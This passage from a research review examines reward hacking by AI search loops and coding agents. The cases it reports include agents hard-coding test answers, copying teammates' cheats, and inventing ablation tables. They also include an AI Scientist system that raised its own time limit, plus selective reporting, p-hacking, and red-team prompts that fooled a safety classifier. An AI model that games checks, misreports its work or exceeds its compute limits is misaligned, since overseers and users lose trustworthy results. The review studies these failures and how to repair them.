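They spread because ACES chooses a cell before it chooses a puzzle. Suppose one cell holds a single puzzle, another holds 100 equally hard ones, and the loop draws on both cells equally often. The lone puzzle then serves as an example 100 times as often as any one of the others. This is true even if the lone puzzle is very easy, because its cell has no other puzzle to choose.

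*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes the generator as lying to the labeller. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because a model asked for a puzzle about recursion and hashing will naturally describe its puzzle in those terms, even if the code falls short. Dharna, Lu and colleagues also say the false claims appeared in code comments, during a test that began with only three puzzles, whereas Pourcel and colleagues mention descriptions and preliminary experiments.

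Pourcel and colleagues addressed this by having a separate model call write the description. This call receives the puzzle and its solution but not the requested skills, so it cannot simply repeat the request. They say this reduces the problem but warn that any score or label from a model can still be exploited. As a check, they also measured the variety of the puzzles with several text-comparison models that the loop did not use.

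The difficulty rating is harder to exploit because it depends on real attempts to solve each puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues thought of one possible exploit but never observed it. A puzzle could ignore the answer and report success at random, with a 1-in-50 chance on each attempt. Over 50 attempts, it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one success, which is enough to stay in the archive, and it would usually look extremely hard.

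### Rainbow Teaming: a search that fooled its classifier

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar archive for safety testing. It searches for prompts that make a target model give unsafe answers, so that developers can train the model to resist them. The archive keeps the most effective prompt for each combination of features, such as the type of risk and the style of the request.

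In the first version, the score was a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found kinds of text that the classifier could not handle reliably. The classifier began to mark safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that did not produce unsafe answers.

Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison. A model judge compares the answer to a new prompt with the answer to the prompt already in that cell and picks the less safe one. It judges each pair several times and in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position, and the majority verdict is used.

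To compare the two designs, Samvelyan and colleagues also rated the results with GPT-4, which neither version used for selection. The version that selected by the Llama Guard classifier's score did better on that score but worse on GPT-4's ratings. They interpret the difference as reward hacking. GPT-4 also makes errors as a judge, but the search could not select for them.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have given much warning. On a sample of 100 answers, Llama Guard agreed with human raters 78% of the time and GPT-4 did so 81% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another 83% of the time. A classifier can do well on such a sample and still fail on the unusual answers that a search selects because the classifier overrates them.

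The comparison also kept the search from stalling. The classifier's score could not exceed 1, so once a prompt reached that value, no better prompt could replace it, and the archive soon almost stopped changing. When two answers were both unsafe, the judge could still prefer one, so the search continued to improve its prompts.

A judge's consistent biases persist when it compares answers in pairs. For example, a judge that gives extra credit for certain words will also tend to choose the answer that contains them. *PrefPO* (2026) describes a prompt optimizer that uses pairwise comparisons and rewrites only the losing prompt. The optimizer exploited the evaluation criteria in 37% of cases, compared with 86% for TextGrad, which revises a prompt using written criticism. The suggested reasons are that comparisons are easier to make reliably than absolute ratings, and that changes build up more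 slowly when the winning prompt is left unchanged. The experiment did not test these reasons separately, and only a model judge decided which prompts counted as exploits.

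## AI-scientist systems: honest experiments and misleading selection

AI-scientist systems apply the search loop to research. They produce ordinary exploits, but even when every experiment is sound and every number is correct, a paper can be misleading if the system ran many experiments and wrote up only the best one.

### From code templates to a tree of experiments

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that Sakana AI built with university researchers to automate machine-learning research from idea to paper. A person supplies a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The system then works through these steps:

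1. A model proposes ideas, rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops those that are too close to published work.
2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the program and runs up to five experiments, planning each one after seeing the previous result.
3. If a run fails or exceeds its time limit, the error goes back to Aider, which gets up to four more attempts.
4. Aider writes the paper from its notes and plots.
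5. An automated reviewer scores the paper using a major conference's guidelines.

Each paper cost about $10 to $15. In the full design, the reviews go into an archive and influence later ideas, so the search could learn to exploit the reviewer's errors. In the reported experiments, however, Lu and colleagues saved time by generating ideas without waiting for reviews, so those runs didn't test whether the system would learn to tailor its papers to its reviewer.

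*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a successor that needs no template and arranges its experiments in a tree. Lu, Lu and colleagues give the current account in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Nature, March 2026). The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Within a stage, GPT-4o selects working experiments to develop further, based on their metrics, training behaviour and plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next stage.

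The automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the tree contained more experiments. A larger tree gives the system more chances to improve its method, but also more lucky results to choose from. The reviewer is given only the finished paper, so it can't distinguish a better method from a lucky result.

On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers at another conference agreed with each other at the same rate. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

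The team also submitted three papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, with the organizers' consent. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, probably enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had filtered the system's outputs at each stage, so the one-in-three success rate does not apply to unfiltered papers. The successful paper reported a negative result. The workshop wanted such results, so there was less reason than usual to favour positive findings.

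### Edits to the run script

In one run of the 2024 system, the experiment script relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, the code saved a copy of the model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments hit the time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. Dharna and colleagues show one such edit, which raised the limit from two hours to four.

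The developers told Dharna and colleagues that these were "sneaky ways to run code for longer". But Aider may have raised the time limit simply because the pipeline sent it the time-out error and asked it to fix the code. Raising the limit is the shortest fix for that error, and in ordinary programming it is often the right one. The relaunching script is harder to explain, but it may have been a clumsy attempt to start another run.

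Both edits changed how much computing the system could use, but neither exploited the score. A model that trains for four hours instead of two may really be better, and an accurate evaluator would report that. The change in computing use still matters to whoever pays for the computers. It is also a security problem, because a time limit offers little protection if the program can rewrite it. Lu and colleagues recommend running the system in an isolated environment with restricted storage and internet access.

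A longer run becomes an exploit if the score is valid only for equal training times, for instance when a paper compares its method with a baseline that trained for only two hours. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system often lacked the resources to run experiments that controlled for running time or model size, and that this led to misleading conclusions.

The same system also produced real exploits of the score. In the language-modelling experiments, the score was perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next character. A few of the system's ideas lowered perplexity by leaking information about later characters into the prediction, which gave the model part of the answer.

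The system also made errors when writing its papers. One paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better on that measure. An early prompt required the system to always include ablations, and it sometimes invented a whole table of them when it had run none. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling it to include only results it had observed. Anyone with the logs can catch a false number by comparing it with the recorded one, but that comparison doesn't reveal when a paper reports a true number and leaves out the others.

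### Twenty experiments, one paper

Suppose a pipeline tests 20 variants of a method that has no effect. It runs each experiment properly and tests the result at the 5% level, so each variant has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The pipeline then writes up only the best experiment, and a reader assumes the risk of a false positive was 5%.

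The winning result can look more than marginal by chance alone. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no effect. In 20 independent tests of useless variants, the smallest p-value is below 0.034 half the time. Selection also inflates the apparent size of the effect, as it inflated the scores of Gideoni and colleagues' agent designs. If chance moves each variant's measured accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best of 20 useless variants will appear, on average, about 0.9 points better than it is.

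If the paper reports all 20 experiments, the results are the same, but readers can compare them with what chance would produce:

| Positive results out of 20 | Probability if the method does nothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 37.7% |
| 2 | 18.9% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% |

One positive result in 20 is the most likely outcome for a method that does nothing. A reader can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 experiments must then reach p = 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. Another option is to repeat the winning experiment on new data. A useless method passes this second test 5% of the time, so the whole procedure produces a false finding in about 3% of cases.

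Lu and colleagues examined one paper written by their 2024 system that included the results of every experiment the system had run. They found this useful for following how the idea had developed, but listed it among the paper's flaws because standard papers don't present intermediate results. A reviewer that rewards conventional papers could therefore lead a pipeline to omit these results.

In real pipelines, experiments that share test data tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than the 64% in this example. But a pipeline can run far more than 20 experiments and build later ones on the luckiest earlier ones. The version in Nature repeats some experiments with new random seeds and reports their mean and standard deviation. If the average leaves out the winning run, this removes luck from the seed, but not luck from the test data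 when every repeat uses the same test set.

### Four tests of two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, for four kinds of bad practice. They invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to build a classifier to tell whether a sequence of coloured shapes followed a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

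Luo and colleagues first tested how the systems choose benchmarks. They gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names, listed the best previous accuracy on each, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, whatever the order. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 preferred easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 47.1% of its choices, but only 18.0% when the previous accuracies were hidden. It chose before running any experiments, so its choices were not based on how well its own method had performed.

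To test for data leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a perfect classifier could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They ran each system 20 times and found no such peeking. (In a talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, said that the systems did peek, but the paper reports that neither did.)

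The AI Scientist-v2 still scored above the limit in five runs, three of them with a perfect 100%, because it had used a sample of the data or generated new data. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. The resulting papers did not always mention the substitutions. One was explained in Agent Laboratory's logs as a way to speed up training or prototyping, which is sensible while developing code but makes the final score meaningless. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours such shortcuts, but they did not test this.

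Luo and colleagues tested for misuse of metrics by defining two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many different colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one version came out lower. A system looking for flattering results would report only the higher one. What Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which the prompt listed the two versions. When the shape version came first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favourable. When the colour version came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used other measures. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

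The last test examined selection after the fact. Both systems use a model judge, which can see test results, to decide which experiments to build on or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each judge made 200 choices from the original sets and 200 from the altered ones.

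| Candidate the judge chose | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both judges used the test scores, so the test set was no longer held out, and The AI Scientist-v2's judge relied on them heavily. A judge that didn't use the scores would still have made much the same choices both times.

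The experiment does not measure how much this inflates the accuracy in finished papers. Candidates with poor validation results and excellent test results must be rare in practice, and the inflation may often be small. If five candidates each have a true accuracy of 80%, the best test score among them will be on average about 0.5 points too high with 10,000 test examples and about 1.5 points too high with 1,000, or less if their errors overlap. The inflation grows with the number of candidates, and in machine learning a claimed improvement can be only a point or two.

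It is unclear from the Nature article whether the current version of The AI Scientist still has this flaw. The article's methods section mentions training and validation metrics among the results the system saves, but describes no step that hides test results from the model that chooses between experiments. Lu and colleagues do list a lack of methodological rigour among the system's common failures.

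### Logs compared with the finished paper

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect these problems. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. When the systems had not produced enough examples, as with data leakage, the researchers planted the problem in the code and logs. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code together.

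| Problem | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as guessing, which would be right half the time. Adding the logs and code raised the share of cases of selection after the fact that it caught from 32% to 67%. The logs include the discarded experiments, and a paper that omits them gives an auditor little evidence of selection. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any machine-generated paper.

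Even with everything available to it, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. An auditor like this could help an editor decide which papers to examine more closely, but not which to reject.

### Later tests on data analysis

Two studies from 2026 tested general coding agents that analyse data, to which the 20-experiment calculation applies more directly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Reporting the best of 15 independent tests would give a rate of 54%, and reaching 98% would take about 76 tests. Asking for a compelling finding encouraged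 selection, so a neutral question might well produce lower rates.

The agents tried to correct for running several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they decided which analyses to count after seeing the data. Suppose an agent runs 20 tests, keeps the five most promising and applies the Bonferroni correction for five. The threshold is then 0.01, and the chance of a false positive is still about 18%.

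Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that requires rerunning the agent. They run it on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate a ratio, λ, by taking how often the agent chooses that analysis on subsamples where it gives a p-value at least as small as the original, and dividing by how often the agent chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a p-value that small, given that the agent chose this analysis, is λ times the original p-value.

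If a pipeline always reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, the corrected value is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰, so a reported 0.034 becomes 0.50. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. In one application to real data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. The correction requires many extra runs of the agent and assumes the agent's way of choosing is stable.

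Selection can also happen when nobody asks for a striking result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same data and question, plus a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the 100. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing effects of immigration, and the gap between them was 72% of the gap among 42 human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

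The gap was close to zero in the first round. It grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose which model to report, so both steps contributed to the bias.

Reviewers who saw only a summary of the reported analysis mostly found nothing seriously wrong. A model judge passed 137 of 160 analyses, and most of the human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers may well have been right, since each analysis could be defensible on its own. Miao and colleagues suggest running many agents on the same question and reporting what share of the analyses would support a claim at least as extreme as the one reported.

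Researchers usually guard against selective reporting by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that this does not work for studies that depend on a language model's output, because a researcher can try many analyses on a released model and then register the one that worked. It proposes registering the plan for the next model instead, before anyone can run it.

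## Controlled studies: how often it happens and what the loop adds

Researchers tend to publish an exploit because it is striking, so the known cases reveal little about how often search loops produce one. To measure the rate, researchers must run many searches under the same conditions and rescore every result with a held-out test.

### Public gains without private gains

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI had a model spend 100 steps editing a program in each run. A tree search used a public score to choose which version to develop next, while a private score stayed hidden. They compared three models in five configurations, with three trials per task, for a total of nearly 2,400 runs. They later reprinted the study with a larger one, *SpecBench* (2026).

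Forty-three tasks asked for faster GPU kernels. The public score was the speedup of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. Ten more tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of problems such as scheduling and packing, where the public score covered a few test cases and the private score covered the full set. A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. These are the rates for the plain search loop:

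| Model | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The true rate of exploits is probably much lower, because honest work can also count as hacking under this definition. For example, if an operation takes 2% of training time and a new kernel does it twice as fast, training takes only 1% less time, a gain that timing noise can easily hide. A kernel that fails the private evaluation also counts, even if the cause is an ordinary bug. On ALE-Bench, the definition amounts to overfitting the public test cases.

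On the kernel tasks, the gap between public and private success grew from 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the real improvements and later steps increasingly select exploits. That may be right, but the gap could also grow because a run can't count as hacking until it beats the public baseline, and more runs beat it as the steps accumulate. Noise also adds to the gap, since the fastest of 100 timings can look like an improvement when nothing has changed. The share of public improvements that hold up in private would be a better measure, but the paper doesn't give it for each step.

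The other four configurations added a self-review, in which the model read its own search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, later prompts included a warning.

| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
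| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, which is hard to explain. Each kernel figure covers up to 387 runs, so a drop of 17 points is large, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Reviewing every new best score had opposite effects on the two benchmarks.

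*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that reward hacking declined along a line of self-rewriting agents, a finding that rests on the same kind of comparison. The later agents may have cheated less, or they may have written kernels that sped up a whole network more.

### What a gap in test scores measures

*SpecBench* has coding agents build 30 complete programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification requires. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates.

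Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search strategies. The 90th percentile of this gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

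In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. The lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had earlier written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the lookup program scored higher on the visible tests.

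Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more typical database program was poorly engineered. It handled each type of query separately and its parts could not share information, so it passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A compiler that Claude had built under human supervision, without any optimization on SpecBench, also had a gap of 14.5 points. It compiled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, which its own test suite had never included.

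Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. In those cases, the agents may have been unable to build what the specification required, whatever the tests rewarded.

Hidden tests therefore measure how far a visible score overstates quality, but counting exploits still requires reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark where agents can easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A model judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

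In *SpecBench*, longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. The search strategy mattered less than the model. Codex had its largest gap when the search always built on the best version so far, while another agent, OpenCode, did worse with tree search.

### Iteration against independent sampling

These experiments all used a loop, so they can't separate the effect of iteration from the effect of making many attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks. Each system made 40 runs of 200 iterations per task. For the control, the same model wrote 8,000 programs from the task description alone.

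The comparison mainly measures performance rather than exploits. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, so each candidate uses, on average, 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. With equal token budgets and the known exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

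Counting tokens made less difference than the paper's title suggests. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, evolution's average advantage over sampling was only 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens. The comparison stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget might favour evolution more.

The largest apparent advantage came from an exploit. When scheduling 300 database transactions for high throughput, the AdaEvolve system seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only three transactions. When Oved and colleagues required all 300, the factor fell to 1.02.

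This is some of the most direct evidence on what a loop adds to an exploit. Given the fivefold lead, the 8,000 independent samples presumably contained no exploit that scored as well as the loop's. After the loop found its exploit, selection spread it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. But iteration did not always lead to this outcome, since all 40 winning programs from another system, EvoX, scheduled every transaction.

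Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The evaluator for Cloudcast, the data-copying problem that Cheng and colleagues also used, had another flaw. It calculated costs from a description of the network that the candidate program supplied, so a program could copy all the data and still report a false cost. Running the program again gave the same wrong cost, so Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing the candidate's network with the real one.

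How much iteration helps also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues compared models as optimizers, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B did about equally well without search on a 60-city route problem. Under the same search loop, Gemini kept improving, while Mistral produced many new routes but gained little from them.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested loophole discovery more directly. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers or regulators later closed, removed the corrections, and asked a model for strategies that would do well under the original rules. A second model simulated the results. The table shows the share of these loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts.

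| Method | With the first strategy found | With all strategies found |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 33.8% | 53.8% |
| Repeated prompting with a list of closed loopholes | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 43.4% | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% |

Evolutionary search led early but ended up finding no more loopholes than independent sampling. Repeated prompting did worse than sampling, so feedback alone didn't help here. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, found the most, although its 7.5-point lead over sampling was measured on only 32 regulations. The training loop also closed each loophole once the model had exploited it, which rewards variety and keeps any single exploit from dominating the way one did in the transaction task.

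Liu and colleagues also asked for loopholes directly, but only to measure how often the model refused. They report that the model refuses mainly when a prompt is openly harmful, and rarely when it presents the task as maximizing a reward. Most prompts in a search loop present the task that way, so refusals are unlikely to stop an exploit there.

### Exploits that spread through examples

Two groups showed in 2024 that feedback can lead to reward hacking even when a model's weights stay fixed. Alexander Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. In one of their experiments, a model rewrote its own tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. Jane Pan and colleagues had a model revise essays using another model's ratings and found that the ratings could rise while human readers saw no improvement.

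In both studies, the model worked on its own earlier output. More recent experiments test whether an exploit also spreads when a model sees another model's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Some agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry labeled accepted or rejected.

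Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This often-quoted contrast comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from teams whose members had written the records themselves. Agents that saw a cheat may therefore have been working on problems where cheating was easier. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record:

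| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but Luna cheated in 44% of cases without seeing an example. One reason may be a sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and had not been given the sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

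Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. A model reviewer that examined the code rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. A rejected program still shows how to pass the test, so a search loop that puts flagged exploits into later prompts as examples to avoid could spread them.

An archive of past winners works much like Vaid's record of accepted code, with a high score in place of the label. It makes little difference whether the model believes the example is its own. Agents copied an accepted cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Vaid's agents also had a rule against cheating and had to write a new program. A search loop, by contrast, usually asks the model to edit the winning program, so an exploit survives unless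 the model removes it. Copying may well be more common in a real loop, though Vaid did not test one.

Some loops also reuse winners from one task as examples for another, as the AI CUDA Engineer did. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over to a new problem mainly when the agent could still see the old one. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most search loops start each call afresh, so whether an exploit spreads should depend largely on which programs the loop puts into the prompt.

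*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized experiment, found no clear evidence that cheating spread between agents. But cheating had little chance to spread, because agents posted messages in only 9 of the 140 teams with a cheating peer. Agents using GPT models never read the peer's message, since they submitted their work as soon as the tests passed. In a search loop, the parent program is already in the prompt, so every call includes it.

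### Newer models and long searches

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code but, when asked, correctly identified this as something the user would not want. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

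Some of the newest models cheat much less, but the improvement depends heavily on the developer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. On average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same month as the OpenAI models, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

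The ranking can also depend on the test. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A low exploit rate offers limited protection in a long search. If each call had a 0.8% chance of producing a top-scoring exploit, a loop would have an even chance of finding one within 87 calls. To keep the risk over 1,000 calls below 5%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Confirming a rate that low would take around 60,000 test calls with no exploits. Gray Swan's rate is per agent run, which can include many calls, so this calculation only gives a sense of scale.

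An average over many scenarios can also hide a high rate in one. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of 0.8%. A search loop sends all its calls to the same task, so the rate for that task is the one that matters. That rate can also change during the search. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of Vaid's cases with no example in view and in 86% with one, so a low starting rate may protect a loop only until the first exploit enters its archive.

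Reinforcement learning can tolerate rare exploits better than a search loop that keeps its highest-scoring candidate, because such a loop can adopt an exploit after a single success. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes experiments in which researchers first taught a small model to produce certain empty answers occasionally, then trained it against flawed model judges. They multiplied how often the model gave each type of answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where one type took over, the first to do so was the type with the highest product, but only after the judge had rewarded it between 234 and 804 times. In one run without the initial teaching, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts, and none took over.

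Tests of cheating may also miss accidental exploits, such as the one in which five missing characters let cache policies keep every token. Training a model not to cheat would prevent such mistakes only if it also made the model more careful.

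## What the cases share and which repairs worked

The table compares the main cases. "Not reported" means nobody has published the reasoning behind the exploit, which may or may not have appeared in a call.

| Case | Score | What the evaluator did not check | What the proposer received | Did a call state the exploit? | Who noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer, memory exploit | speed of kernels that pass a correctness test | whether the kernel computed the answer itself | error summaries, fast earlier kernels | not reported | outside users | stricter harness |
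| Darwin Gödel Machine, node 114 | logs free of invented tool use | whether the agent still wrote the markers | code and log from a failed task | no stated aim, but a code comment mentions the markers | developers | none reported |
| AlphaEvolve, functions on a grid | a bound computed from the function | values between test points | scores, earlier programs | not reported | researchers | exact arithmetic, simpler functions |
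| OpenEvolve, cache policies | accuracy with a reduced cache | number of tokens kept | scores, earlier programs | not reported | researchers | exact count |
| Load balancer | balance and running time | whether every expert had a copy | scores, earlier programs | not reported | researchers | one copy of each expert required |
| AdaEvolve, transactions | throughput | whether the schedule included all 300 | scores, earlier programs | not reported | researchers comparing systems | all 300 required |
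| Prompt optimizer, fixed preamble | a judge's verdict on explanations | whether more than the wording improved | failed cases and verdicts | not reported | developer | no mechanical repair |
| Same system, cached answers | pass rate | whether the agent had read the answers | files with old results | yes | developer, through an impossible case | files deleted, tools removed |
| ACES, puzzle labels | place in an archive of skills | whether the puzzle needed those skills | example puzzles, requested skills | not reported | developers | separate call writes the description |
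| Rainbow Teaming | a classifier's estimate of harm | whether the answer was really unsafe | earlier prompts | not reported | developers | comparison of answers in pairs |
| The AI Scientist, time limit | no direct gain | whether the code kept its time limit | time-out errors | the edit openly raised the limit | developers | isolated environment recommended |

Suspiciously good scores exposed several of these exploits. AlphaEvolve's functions scored above a proven maximum, the cache policies did as well as a full cache, and the agents with cached answers passed a case that no agent could pass without cheating. Comparing a score with a known limit takes almost no effort, and it works even when nobody has guessed the flaw.

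### The common pattern and its variations

In nearly every case, the evaluator left some property unchecked, an easy change to that property raised the score, and selection kept the result. For the cache policies, the property was the number of tokens kept, and the change was deleting five characters. A repair can check the property, make the change harder, or stop selection from keeping the result.

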